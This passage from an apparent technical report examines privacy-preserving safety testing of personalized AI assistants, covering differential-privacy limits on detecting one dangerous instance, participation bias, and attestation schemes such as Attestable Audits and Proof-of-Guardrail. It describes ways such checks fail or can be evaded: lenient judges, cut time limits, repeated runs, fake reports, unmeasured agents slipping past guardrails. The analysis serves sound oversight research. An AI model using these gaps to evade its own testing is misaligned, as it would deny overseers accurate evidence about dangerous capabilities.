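In Google's 2025 system, the unit of privacy was a single upload from a device. Cheu and colleagues note that protecting each user for each week requires planning the upload schedule carefully. Suppose Marta's laptop uploads once a week and each upload has ε = 1. By simple addition, her total over the year is ε = 52, which allows a likelihood ratio of more than 10²² and so gives her no meaningful guarantee. The earlier rule gives a worse total, 127, because it improves on addition only when the individual ε values are small. If she also uses the assistant on her phone with the same memories, her total doubles.

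Cheu and colleagues were working on a fix in which each upload would carry an identifier and a time inside its encrypted part. Software in the enclave would use these to group uploads that belong to the same unit, such as one user's data for one week. This would also help when a device must delete its data after two days but the unit covers seven. With one-week units, Marta would still have 52 units a year.

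An assessor who reads "ε = 1" therefore has to ask what the guarantee covers and for how long. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid and lists "privacy hazards", which are common mistakes in putting the mathematics into practice.

### One dangerous instance

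Suppose the base model can't do a dangerous task, and the developer has set the threshold so high that no instance should pass it by luck. The expected number of passing instances is therefore zero. The developer publishes one noisy count at ε = 1 and investigates if it is above some limit.

If the developer accepts a false alarm 5% of the time, the limit is 2.3, because Laplace noise exceeds 2.3 with probability ½e^(−2.3) = 5%. If one instance passes the threshold, the true count is 1, so the noise only has to exceed 1.3. That happens with probability ½e^(−1.3) = 13.6%, so the developer sees nothing unusual about 86% of the time.

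The low figure might look like a fault of the alarm rule, but the definition of differential privacy itself imposes it. Kairouz and colleagues show that the definition is equivalent to limits on the two errors of a statistical test. One error is the false alarm, and the other is the missed detection. For any test that tries to tell whether one particular report is in the data,

e^ε × (false alarm rate) + (missed detection rate) ≥ 1 − δ

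The detection rate is one minus the missed detection rate. With δ = 0, it can therefore be at most e^ε times the false alarm rate, which here is 2.72 × 5% = 13.6%. The simple alarm already reaches this limit, so neither a better statistical method nor a larger fleet can raise the detection rate. The developer can raise the limit by accepting more false alarms, but even at a 20% false alarm rate it is only 54%.

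Applying both of the paper's limits again for each further instance gives ceilings for larger numbers:

| Instances above the threshold | Chance of an alarm with Laplace noise (%) | Ceiling for any method (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 13.6 | 13.6 |
| 2 | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| 3 | 75.1 | 76.8 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| 5 | 96.6 | 96.9 |

Five dangerous instances will almost certainly raise the alarm, but one almost certainly won't, because the guarantee that protects one user also hides one dangerous instance. An assessor checking whether any assistant crossed the threshold runs the same test on the same number as an observer checking whether Marta's did. Statisticians normally want both false alarms and misses to be rare, but the aim in privacy is to keep an adversary's error rates high, as *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) explains. The guarantee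 therefore limits the assessor as much as the adversary, whatever the assessor's reasons for looking.

Google's system has the same conflict. Its privacy guarantee holds whatever the analyst asks, so even a well-intentioned prompt asking whether any upload describes making a nerve agent would not reveal the upload if only one did.

Anomaly detection researchers have known for years that differential privacy conflicts with finding unusual records. Okada and colleagues called outlier detection and privacy protection "intrinsically conflicting tasks" and published noisy counts of outliers instead of identifying them. *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection* (2022), a survey, describes the same conflict in fraud detection, where the fraudster is by definition the unusual record. Fraud teams can at least learn from many cases, but for some dangerous capabilities even one case is too many.

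The example assumes an unusually strict test that almost never flags harmless instances. If chance or a faulty judge pushed ten of them over the threshold in a typical round, the exact count would vary by about three from one round to the next, and one extra instance would go unnoticed even without privacy noise. Differential privacy is the main obstacle only when such false positives are very rare.

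Google plans to add k-anonymity to its system, which would then publish a group only if at least k devices contributed to it. With k = 20, a group of 19 would be left out of the report entirely. An attacker can defeat this rule by adding fake devices to a small group, so Cheu and colleagues recommend it only where users trust the operator.

### Ways to find it anyway

The developer can choose a larger ε. If false alarms stay at 5%, one instance raises the alarm 75% of the time at ε = 3 and 97% at ε = 5. But a larger ε also weakens the protection described earlier, so an observer's suspicion of Marta can rise from 1% to 17% at ε = 3 or 60% at ε = 5. Being suspected of having passed a test on making pathogens is damaging, and most of the people suspected would probably be chemists, nurses and students. Still, a developer could more easily defend a total ε of 3 per year for a single yes-or-no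 count than for weekly histograms that nobody acts on.

Researchers have also weakened the definition of differential privacy. *DPOAD* (2022), which proposes a way to outsource anomaly detection, reports that earlier methods based on differential privacy all relaxed the definition, mostly in ways that suit only limited cases. Its own version guarantees ε for a chosen percentage of the data. This is a concern for a safety test because the people outside the guarantee could well be those with unusual memories, such as the bereaved Deborah in PS-Bench.

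A separate response on the device avoids the trade-off between noise and detection. If Marta's laptop finds that her D is above the threshold, it can refuse to load the saved skill responsible, require confirmation before risky tool calls, or simply tell her. Nothing leaves the laptop, so this costs no ε, and the laptop sees its own result without privacy noise. For a single dangerous instance this is probably the best option, but it gives up several things:

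- The developer never learns that the case occurred and can't fix its cause in the base model.
- The laptop acts on one noisy measurement, so it would sometimes restrict a harmless instance, as the safety gate described earlier would.
- An owner who wants the dangerous capability can switch the response off, at least on a machine they control.
- If the response changes something that the provider can see, for example because the assistant stops using a cloud tool, the provider can infer the result, and the noise on the published count does nothing to prevent it.

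The laptop could instead ask Marta to share the transcript. If she agrees, the developer gets a real case to read, but she gives up her protection for that report, and possibly the privacy of clients and relatives who appear in her notes. People who built up a dangerous capability on purpose will say no, so the method finds mainly accidental cases. A colleague who saw the request on Marta's screen would also know that she had passed the threshold. To hide the reason for asking, the software could ask some randomly chosen users with ordinary results too, but this would bother many people who have nothing useful to share.

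## Which instances report and which do not

The noise calculations treated the tested instances as a random sample of all instances in use. But a device has to pass at least six filters before its result counts, and some of them probably remove heavily adapted instances more often than other instances. If Marta's year of notes makes her laptop too slow to finish the test overnight, the aggregate report leaves out users like her.

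### Six filters between the fleet and the report

1. Consent. Apple runs federated tasks only on devices whose owners have opted in to data collection, and Paulik and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the results. The direction is hard to predict. People with sensitive memories have the most reason to decline, while enthusiasts with large memories may be the most willing. As with requests to share transcripts, anyone who built up a dangerous capability on purpose will decline.
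2. Device type and software version. Google's system for federated training accepted only phones with a recent Android version and at least 2 GB of memory, according to Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Federated Learning at Scale*. Heavy users probably own better machines, so this filter may favour them. A badly chosen rule can also let in the wrong people. In *Applied Federated Learning* (2018), Google limited training to users of US and Canadian English but got many phones in India, where US English is a common default setting.
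3. Idle, charging and on an unmetered network. In one LinkedIn app, 70% of devices were on Wi-Fi, 34% had a battery at least 80% full and 93% had a recent operating system, but only 22% met all three conditions, as Wang, Kannan and colleagues (2023) report in *FLINT*. An agent that works through the night for its owner is never idle, so some of the most adapted agents could be the hardest to test.
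4. Enough local data. A test of memories has nothing to measure on an instance that has none, so the developer would set a minimum. This removes lightly adapted instances and probably raises the average D, since the effect of personalization grew with the amount of data in the 2019 keyboard study.
5. Finishing before the time limit. A large memory can give the model more text to read for every item, and a large skill library can lead an agent to take more steps. Both slow the run down, which gives Marta more time to unplug the laptop. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) calls this "survival bias", because the devices that finish tend to have fast processors and little data to process. The operating system may also stop a task that uses too much memory.
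6. The upload arriving. A score is only a few bytes long, so the size of an instance's memory should hardly matter here. Some protocols make devices wait for one another, though, and *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) warns that waiting increases drop-out and can cause bias.

The losses multiply, so if half of the LinkedIn users had also refused consent for reasons unrelated to their phones, only 11% would have remained before any device ran out of time.

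### How large the bias can be

The best measurements of which devices take part come from federated training, which requires much more work from each device than reporting ordinary usage statistics. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020) recorded when 136,000 phones were charging, locked or on Wi-Fi over one week, then used those records to simulate federated training (*Characterizing Impacts of Heterogeneity in Federated Learning upon Large-Scale Smartphone Data*). More than 30% of the phones had never taken part by the time the model stopped improving. The most active 30% did 81% of the work, compared with 54% in a simulation where every phone was always available.

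Even with the best time limit, an average of 11.6% of the chosen phones failed to deliver in each round, including some cheap phones with a lot of data. When a change in the phone's state interrupted training, the user had picked it up in 46% of cases and unplugged it in 37%. Yang and colleagues also note that heavily used phones are less likely to check in at all. The 30% figure is partly due to the simulated server choosing only 100 phones per round, so a test that invited every phone would reach more of them.

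Servers often invite more devices than they need and discard the slowest; Google's invited 30% extra. In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta (2021) measured the effect of this cutoff on real phones and found that the slowest phones often held the most data. They trained a model to predict the next word and measured its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts better. Discarding the slowest phones raised perplexity from 68.4 to 73.0 across all users, and from 47.8 to 73.2 for users at the 99th percentile of data volume. The average therefore greatly understated the loss for the heaviest users.

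Waiting for every phone avoided the bias but took 131 hours instead of 19. Meta solved this by letting each phone send its result whenever it finished, which took 18 hours and left the mix of participants almost identical to the full population. This is easier to do in testing than in training, because testing doesn't require updating a shared model between rounds. The developer could leave the test open for several weeks, as long as the app version stays the same.

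Missing reports are much less of a problem for light tasks. *PAPAYA Federated Analytics Stack* (2024) describes a query about network speeds that Meta sent to nearly 100 million Android phones. Meta also kept the same data centrally, so it could check the result. The query covered about 85% of the data within 16 hours and over 96% within four days, and the final distribution was nearly identical to the true one. At Google, Bian and colleagues raised the share of devices they reached from 49% to 93%, partly by making the tasks lighter and changing the conditions devices had to meet.

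Meta's job had a ten-second time limit, while a capability test can take hours. Shortening the test would bring in more devices but make their attempts weaker. A developer also could not check the result as Meta did, because nobody holds Marta's true D centrally. No published study appears to have measured which users of a personalized assistant would drop out of such a test.

### Why live experiments can't provide the check

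Google and Apple both check for participation bias by running live comparison experiments, like the one Apple ran on its music model. Apple's teams commonly run these before they release a personalized feature. If the missing phones led to a worse model, the users' results should show it. In 2019, Bonawitz and colleagues had not seen this bias cause problems, though they expected its effect to depend on the application and the population.

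The check works because the new model also reaches people whose phones never took part in training, and because a mistake gives them only a few bad suggestions. The equivalent test for a dangerous capability would be to give one group of users a memory system that might help somebody make a pathogen, then compare the number of attacks with that in a second group. Nobody would do this on purpose, and attacks are so rare that both groups would probably have none, whatever the instances could do.

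A live comparison could still measure milder behaviour. A provider that runs its assistant in the cloud could randomly assign users to have memory on or off, then compare how often its filters flag conversations in each group. This would show what users ask for and what they get, but not what an instance can do on tasks no user has tried.

### Between 0.03% and 70.03%

Suppose that 30% of instances report and 0.1% of those are above the threshold. Leaving aside grading errors and privacy noise, the rate for the whole fleet is

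θ = r × p + (1 − r) × q

where r is the share that reports, p is the rate among reporting instances and q is the unknown rate among the rest. Without any assumption about the missing instances, q can be anything from 0 to 100%:

lowest: 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 0% = 0.03%

highest: 0.3 × 0.1% + 0.7 × 100% = 70.03%

In a fleet of 100,000 where 70,000 instances sent no report, at least 30 instances are above the threshold and as many as 70,030 could be. The upper figure is implausible, but ruling it out requires an assumption about the instances that sent nothing.

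The range is always as wide as the missing share, so a larger fleet doesn't narrow it. An upper limit of 1% would require 99.1% of instances to report. Meta's 96%, if it applied here, would give an upper limit of 4.1%. The lower limit is more useful, because 30 dangerous instances may be enough reason to act whatever the other 70,000 can do.

### Assumptions that narrow the range

The assessor could assume that the missing instances are at most k times as likely to be above the threshold as the reporting ones. The upper limit then falls to 0.73% with k = 10 and to 0.24% with k = 3. Varying k shows how much the conclusion depends on the assumption, but without data on the missing instances, the assessor has no reason to prefer 3 over 10.

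A more specific assumption is that missing instances resemble reporting ones with the same level of use. The developer then groups instances by memory size and scales up each group separately. In this invented fleet, as before, 30% report and 0.1% of those are above the threshold:

| Memory size | Instances in fleet | Reports | Reports above threshold | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
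| Small | 60,000 | 24,000 | 6 | 15 |
| Medium | 30,000 | 5,400 | 9 | 50 |
| Large | 10,000 | 600 | 15 | 250 |
| Total | 100,000 | 30,000 | 30 | 315 |

The estimated rate is 0.315%, about three times the rate among the instances that reported, because the instances most likely to exceed the threshold were the least likely to finish. Each report from the large group stands for about 17 instances, so its privacy noise also grows 17 times, from 1.4 instances to 24 at ε = 1.

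Morishita (2026), in *Who Trains Matters*, gives the general version of this method for federated training. It treats selection as two stages. Enrolment depends on things like consent and device type, while participation in a round depends on things like battery and network. The chance that an instance reports is

P(reports) = P(enrolled) × P(takes part, if enrolled)

and each report gets a weight of one divided by this chance. In simulations on synthetic data, correcting only the second stage left an error that further rounds of training didn't remove. A developer who adjusts for chargers and Wi-Fi but ignores refusals would make the same mistake.

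The method requires every kind of instance to have some chance of reporting, since no weight can make up for a group that sends nothing. Within each group, whether an instance reports must also be unrelated to its result. *Asking the Crowd the Right Question* (2026), which studies a related correction, calls this "an assumption about the deployment that the data cannot check". If every reporting instance differs from the missing ones in the same way, comparing the reports with one another won't reveal the difference.

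Other records can still expose a bad assumption. Google's training system logged each phone's model, software version, running time, memory use and errors, and the stage at which it stopped, without personal information. Apple also collects figures on how much data its on-device store holds. With records like these, the developer could make two checks:

- Within each memory group, compare the instances that finished with those that started and failed. If the failed ones had twice as many saved skills, the groups are too coarse.
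- Compare early results with late ones. If the share above the threshold rises from the first night to the fourth, it is probably higher still among devices that never finish.

These records don't cover people who refused consent. When a user opts out, Apple's store deletes its data and stops accepting new data. For that group, the developer may have only totals, such as the number of users by region or device class. Morishita proposes weighting the enrolled devices to match such totals, but this corrects only for differences that the totals capture. For an agent like OpenClaw that runs on users' own machines, the developer may not even know how many instances exist.

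### Following up the missing instances

A follow-up sample replaces some of the assumptions with data. The developer draws 1,000 missing instances at random and tries much harder to test them, with a longer time limit, repeated reminders or payment. The server doesn't need a list of who failed to report, because each device can check whether it finished and draw its own random number. The test has to stay the same, or the results won't be comparable.

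If all 1,000 finish and none is above the threshold, the rate among missing instances is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. The fleet's upper limit is then

0.03% + 0.7 × 0.3% = 0.24%

If only 600 finish, the assessor again knows nothing about 40% of the missing instances, or 28% of the fleet, and the upper limit returns to about 28.2%. The follow-up is still worthwhile because it reduces the unknown share of the fleet from 70% to 28%. If logs show that the 600 that finished had smaller memories than the 400 that didn't, the assessor shouldn't treat the 600 as typical.

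### Should users be able to refuse?

Consent is the only filter that a developer can remove by changing its terms of use. The developer could make testing a condition of using the memory feature, so that Marta would have to either let her laptop run the test or use the assistant without memory.

The main argument for requiring every user to take part is that a dangerous instance mostly puts people other than its user at risk. Letting users refuse protects those users, but the people their assistants might harm have no say in the decision. Refusal benefits the people the test most needs to reach. It also limits what any assessor can conclude. If 40% of users refuse, an assessor who makes no assumptions about their instances can't put the upper limit on the share of dangerous instances below 40%, however well the test runs on the other devices. A well-designed test uses some of each user's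 electricity and collects one score, which is hidden in a noisy total.

One reason to ask for consent is that people who let an assistant remember things haven't agreed to safety testing, even if only a number leaves the laptop. Another is that a developer with the right to test everyone could later use that right to collect information unrelated to safety. In the EU, consent that a company requires as a condition of using a service may not count as freely given, so the company would probably need a different legal basis for mandatory testing.

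Requiring participation may also work less well than expected. People who object can turn memory off or switch to software that nobody tests, and some of them will be the users of most concern. An owner who controls the machine can block the test or send a fake result. The other five filters would remain, and a large memory would still make a run slower.

Compulsory testing seems easiest to justify for agents that have saved skills and powerful tools and run in the provider's own cloud. These agents are the most likely to gain a dangerous capability, and the provider can test them without using anyone's laptop or battery. For ordinary chat memory on a personal device, asking the user first is probably better, as long as the aggregate report includes the number of people who refused.

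A developer could also require every device to run the test and apply the on-device safeguards described earlier, but let owners decide whether to send a score. This would protect third parties from some of the instances whose owners refuse to report, but the assessor would still know nothing about the instances that don't report.

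## Proof that the agreed test was run

Correcting for missing instances does not help if the reports that do arrive are wrong. When Marta's laptop sends a D of 12, the assessor needs to be able to trust that it ran the agreed items with the agreed judge, on the assistant that Marta uses. Encryption, enclaves and noise can assure Marta that nobody read her notes, but they may not show the assessor that the agreed test was run.

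### Privacy proof and test proof

*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (2023) treats input privacy and output verification as separate goals. Input privacy means that somebody can process data without seeing it. Output verification means that an outsider can check how a result was produced. A tester could achieve one without the other, either by running the agreed test in front of witnesses but publishing Marta's notes, or by keeping her notes private but running the wrong test on them.

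Google's enclave system for Recorder is designed to prove much more about privacy than about the analysis. Its access policy leaves out the exact processing of each upload and the exact limits on contributions because, as Cheu and colleagues explain, a proof of differential privacy does not need them. Google supplies the language model's weights and prompt at run time.

If a developer used such a system for a safety test and mistakenly loaded an old judge that passes almost everything, the noise would still be correct, every phone's check of the software would still succeed, and the report would show almost no harmful answers. Leaving the analysis open is sensible for usage statistics, because analysts keep changing their questions, but a safety test needs a stricter policy that also fixes the judge's weights and instructions. Each upload carries the policy that was in force when it left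 the phone, so the developer could not then change the judge after the data had arrived.

### Remote attestation step by step

The proof that a test ran rests on remote attestation, the hardware-signed statement of which software is running. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe the procedure. For a test program in an enclave, it has four steps:

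1. Measure. As the program loads, the hardware computes its hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single byte. This string is the measurement, m.
2. Commit. The program runs on an input x, gets a result r and computes d = Hash(x, r), which ties the result to that input.
3. Sign. The hardware or its firmware signs m and d with a protected key.
4. Verify. The assessor checks the signature against a certificate from the chip maker or cloud provider, then builds the program from its published source code and compares its hash with m. Finally, the assessor hashes x and r and compares the result with d.

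This proof means little unless the source code is public, because m shows only that this code ran. Readers need the code to check that the program computes d correctly. Jin and colleagues changed a line of the program, a byte of the signed document and the result itself, and verification detected all three changes.

The assessor normally also sends a fresh random number for the hardware to sign, so that nobody can pass off an old attestation as a new one. Software that verifies attestations can get this check wrong, and *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) reports such a fault in reference code.

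### Attestable Audits

A complete safety test built on these steps comes from Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*. They consider a developer who won't hand over a model's weights and an auditor who won't hand over the questions. The protocol has three stages:

1. Prepare (optional). An enclave receives the encrypted model, compresses it and publishes an attestation that links the hash of the compressed model to the hash of the full one.
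2. Audit. A new enclave receives the model from the developer and the test code and questions from the auditor. It runs the test and releases a single aggregate result, R. An attestation in a public log ties R to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
3. Use. Another enclave serves users. It loads the developer's model and shuts down if the hash differs from the one on record. Each reply comes with an attestation that links the model, the prompt, the reply and R.

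The team ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in Amazon's Nitro Enclaves on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These were MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions; XSum, which tests summarization; and ToxicChat, which contains real user messages, some of them toxic.

| Set-up | MMLU accuracy (%) | Summary similarity | Toxic answers (%) | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens |
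|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4-bit model | 51.4 | 0.47 | 2.4 | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| Same number of processor cores, no enclave, 4-bit model | 52.6 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor, no enclave, 16-bit model | 58.9 | 0.58 | 2.6 | 202 | $0.12 |

The enclave itself hardly changed the scores. Most of the gap between its scores and those from the graphics processor comes from compression and a shorter context. The preparation stage proves that the small model came from the large one, but the two behave differently, so a developer who deploys the large model has tested something slightly different.

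The paper understates the overhead when it gives it as 21.7 times the cost of inference on a graphics processor, because that ratio uses the cost on an ordinary processor outside any enclave ($2.61 against $0.12). Inference inside the enclave costs $5.80, about 48 times as much as on the graphics processor. For a personalized instance, running the 200 attempts from the earlier noise calculation in the enclave, at 1,000 tokens each, would take 30 hours and cost $11.60, compared with 24 cents on the graphics processor.

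Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics processors with their own enclaves to bring the overhead down to about five times, and the overhead is already becoming less of a problem. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a test of this type on one of its commercial models (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the non-profit AVERI and the Singapore AI Safety Institute ran unpublished prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in enclaves with graphics processors. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the prompts or answers. A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) no longer counts computing overhead as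 the main bottleneck, though the largest models will need enclaves that span many machines.

All of these tests concern a base model. *Attestable Audits* includes statelessness among its security goals, meaning that every user session starts with empty memory and no storage, so nothing one user types can reach another. If the provider put Marta's notes into the prompt, the model's hash would still match and her replies would still carry R, a score measured without any notes. One memory framework in PS-Bench more than tripled DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of harmful answers, and a certificate for the base model would not have shown that increase.

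### Proof-of-Guardrail

Jin and colleagues' system is closer to Marta's case because it handles private material that differs between deployments. It proves that a guardrail, a program that checks an agent's behaviour, ran before the user got a reply. A public program containing the guardrail loads into the enclave first, and the hardware measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, so the measurement doesn't cover the agent. Everything the agent receives or sends passes through the public program.

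The team tested this with OpenClaw agents that used GPT-5.1. The enclave increased response times by 34% on average, and each attestation took about a tenth of a second. The rented machine cost 18.5 times as much per hour as one that can run OpenClaw normally ($0.192 against $0.0104), mainly because the whole guardrail system has to be in the enclave's memory.

The paper warns against advertising the result as proof of safety. Guardrails make mistakes, and a malicious developer can study a public one to get past it. A flaw in the measured program might also let the unmeasured agent avoid the checks. The same caution applies to a federated test, because the attestation will be valid even if the judge is unreliable.

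To reduce the danger from the unmeasured agent, Jin and colleagues suggest letting only prompt text that cannot run as code load late. This rule would allow Marta's notes and custom instructions but exclude a saved skill that includes a script, although skills are probably the part of adapted state most likely to add a dangerous capability.

In this set-up, the calls to GPT-5.1 also leave the enclave. The public code specifies which service the agent calls, but the attestation can't show which model answered. For many personal agents, the proof would therefore not cover the base model unless its provider attests to it too.

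### Joining several parties' secrets

A federated test has at least three parties with something to keep private. The developer has the weights, the assessor has the test items and Marta has the notes. *Cove*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, addresses audits with several parties that don't trust one another. Earlier systems needed a new protocol for each combination of parties and artifacts. *Cove* provides reusable attested computations that an auditor can combine into a multi-stage procedure.

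Its examples are serving a model with proof of its tested capability, running a confidential benchmark, and verifying capabilities between two parties. The working demonstration covers the benchmark. Marta's notes could in principle be another private input, but the examples focus on developers and auditors, so nobody has shown that this works for a fleet of personal assistants.

The demonstration runs on dstack, open-source software for confidential virtual machines, which are enclaves large enough to hold a whole operating system. *Audit of dstack*, by zkSecurity, found that the library for checking attestations did not check whether the issuer had revoked a certificate. An assessor who relies on *Cove* also relies on that library.

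Besides naming every input, the attestation has to cover the order of the steps and what each one may read. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) criticizes an existing platform, Cocos AI, because its signed manifest lists the datasets and algorithms in a computation but does not fix how data moves between them. In a test of Marta's assistant, such a manifest could list the right notes and the right judge for two runs even if the judge read the notes in only one of them. The experiments with added context showed that this difference alone can change verdicts.

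### Six things to tie together

| Part of the test | What happens if the wrong one goes in | Can the developer publish its hash in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The report describes a model that users don't have | Yes |
| Adapted state | D measures somebody else's notes, or none | No |
| Test items | Easier or harder items shift D | Yes, without revealing the items |
| Judge and its instructions | A lenient judge passes harmful answers | Yes |
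| Scoring code | Refusals count as failures, or the threshold moves | Yes |
| Noise | Too little exposes users, too much hides small counts | Yes, for the program that draws it |

Parts of this already exist commercially. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public attestation policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the runtime and the system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before the user's request).

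Settings are easy to leave out of the measurement. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, an essay from a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Gloria Z (2026) considers such gaps perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail. TEEs, or trusted execution environments, are enclaves. The essay cites the security firm Trail of Bits' audit of WhatsApp's private AI service, which repeatedly found that consequential settings, such as feature flags and environment variables, were missing from the measurement. In a capability test, the time limit per item is one such setting. Cutting it from an hour to a minute could bring D to zero without changing anything in the table.

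An attestation also shows that a run took place, but not that it was the only one. A developer could run a noisy count five times and publish the lowest result. A key service like Google's, which limits how often programs may use the data, would prevent this. For tests that don't use such a service, a public log of every started run, including abandoned ones, would expose the repeated runs.

### Is it really Marta's assistant?

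The adapted state is the hardest part to verify. Every user has the same base model, so its hash can be checked against a public value. Marta's notes have no such public value because they are private, unique to her, and may have changed this morning. An attestation that includes their hash proves that the test ran on one particular set of notes, but not that her assistant loads those notes when she talks to it.

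Most mismatches will probably be accidents. For example, the snapshot might miss a folder, or an update might move the memory file. The run that should include memories then has none, D comes out near zero, and the aggregate report counts Marta's instance as one that memories don't affect. With little extra work, the device could catch this by writing a few questions that can be answered only from the notes, such as one about a client's name, and discarding the run if the assistant gets them wrong.

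Deliberate substitution is harder to detect. *The Cognitive Continuity Test* (2026) examines how to decide whether a changed agent state is the legitimate successor of an earlier one. Inspecting the state alone isn't enough, because an unauthorised copy may have the same memories and behaviour, while a legitimate update may change both. A complete copy of the state and its supporting evidence remains valid for a historical audit, but identifying the live instance requires authenticating it while it runs.

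Comparing answers does not help much either, because two sets of notes can give the same answers to twenty questions and differ on the twenty-first. *Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (2026), which studies how AI services recover after an interruption, does not accept equal outputs as evidence that a system has restored the right state. Running the assistant in an enclave is not enough on its own, because the operator could restart it from an older memory. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) therefore calls for extra protection that keeps track of the latest version.

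A provider could tie the test to the live service by extending the rule from *Attestable Audits* that a serving enclave loads only a model whose hash is on record:

1. After each conversation, the memory software records a hash of the new state and a running number. A secret random value goes into the hash so that nobody can use it to confirm a guess about the notes.
2. The test program hashes its snapshot and continues only if the result matches the latest record.
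3. When Marta next opens a conversation, the serving software checks that the memory it loads follows on from the same record, and attests to this.

The assessor would then know that the tested state was in use immediately before and after the test, but only if every conversation goes through the attested software. As Gloria Z points out, an attestation covers one deployment, and the operator can use the same hardware to start a second virtual machine that skips all the checks. Marta's app could partly prevent this by refusing to connect to a server without a valid attestation.

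No such arrangement is convincing for an agent like OpenClaw, whose files sit on the user's machine, because the owner can edit the files, keep two sets or run a second agent. Preventing this would mean taking control of the machine away from its owner, which few people would accept to produce a safety statistic.

Marta's laptop probably could not attest to the whole test anyway. Enclaves that can hold a language model are found mostly in server processors, while the protected areas in phones mainly guard keys and fingerprints. If only D leaves her laptop, her notes stay at home but the assessor has to trust the laptop. If she uploads her notes to an enclave, the assessor gets much better evidence, but her notes have left the laptop. Assistants whose memories are already in the provider's cloud mostly avoid this choice, so they are the best place to start.

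### Fake participants

A server that adds up reports can't determine from the total whether 10,000 reports came from 10,000 people. Differential privacy protects Marta from somebody who surrounds her report with invented ones, but it doesn't stop the invented reports from distorting the statistic. If 50 of 10,000 real instances are above the threshold, the rate is 0.5%. Adding 10,000 invented instances below the threshold would halve the rate to 0.25%, while adding 50 above it would double the count. Noise designed to hide one person is far too small to hide either change.

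Secure aggregation makes fake reports harder to spot, since nobody sees individual reports. The developer can limit the damage by admitting only devices that prove they are genuine and by accepting one report per account. Google's system for federated training used Android's attestation to admit only genuine phones and apps. These checks make fake participants more expensive, but a genuine phone can still run an assistant that nobody uses.

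It also does not help an assessor who distrusts the developer, because the developer issues the accounts. The assessor could demand the number of active accounts recorded in the provider's billing or security systems and compare it with the number of reports. The assessor would then rely on records that the developer had reasons to keep accurate before the test existed.

### How far to trust the hardware

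Gloria Z's essay details the case against relying on enclaves, although its conclusion is hopeful. Enclaves were designed mainly to keep out a dishonest administrator who controls a machine's software. They protect less well against side channels and physical access. The measurement describes the program at launch, and a later flaw in the operating system could change what runs. The hash is also useful only if others can build an identical program from source code, but most build processes still produce small differences.

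The most serious worry in the essay is the chip maker. A few companies create the keys that sign attestations, and anyone holding one of these keys could in principle sign a false attestation without owning the chip. Users can't inspect how the keys were made or stored. The problem is worse when one company fills several roles. In Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, Amazon both operated the machines and vouched for the enclaves, while Google's pilot ran in Google's own cloud.

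The usual response is to add layers, so that one failure doesn't ruin the result. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several vendors. Suppose that each of two vendors has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the other. If the assessor accepts only results that both attest to, a false result requires both to be compromised, so adding the second vendor lowers its chance from 10% to 1%. But each enclave holds the private data, so the chance that at least one leaks it rises from 10% to 19% (1 − 0.9²).

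Other layers of protection avoid this drawback. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes checking which data centre a confidential machine runs in, so that an attestation from a machine elsewhere can't be accepted in place of the expected one. The encrypted addition that Google announced in May 2026 keeps scores secret even if someone breaks into the enclave.

An assessor could also check the test without special hardware by opening ordinary accounts, filling them with invented memories and calculating their D in its own laboratory. If the devices on those accounts sent different values, something in the deployed test would be wrong. The developer must not know which accounts these are. This check would detect a swapped judge or a shortened time limit, but not an owner who hides a second set of notes.

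Gloria Z regards most known weaknesses as fixable, favours open chip designs that outsiders can inspect, and expects commercial demand for private AI services to pay for much of the work. That view seems reasonable for a developer's yearly safety report, where the most likely problems are mistakes and shortcuts. The essay's harder case is an international treaty, where a state has physical access to the machines and influence over chip makers. An assessor who fears cheating by a state should not rely on enclaves alone.

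Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip maker. They are mathematical proofs that a particular computation produced a result, and they reveal nothing else about its inputs. Gloria Z puts the slowdown for language models at several orders of magnitude. At a factor of 1,000, a single 30-minute attempt at a task would take three weeks, so the proofs are not yet practical for capability tests. They also would not fix the weak link, because they cannot show that the notes fed into the computation are the ones Marta's assistant uses.

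## Tests inside a company's own environment

Marta's largest client, a paint manufacturer with 2,000 staff, runs its own assistant in a cloud tenant. The assistant searches formulas and supplier contracts and loads skills that the company's chemists have saved. It would be easier to test than the one on Marta's laptop in most practical ways, but its result would be much harder to hide in an aggregate report because the developer may have only 30 such customers.

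### How a tenant differs from a phone

Marta's notes change only her own assistant, but in a tenant, one chemist's saved skill can change the answers that hundreds of colleagues get. Those answers can also vary by account. In Microsoft's example, a director and an intern get different results from the same agent because their accounts reach different knowledge sources. The tester therefore has to pick an account. D could be zero under an intern's account while the chemists have an assistant that passes the test. The account with the widest access is probably the right choice, but the company will be least willing to lend it.

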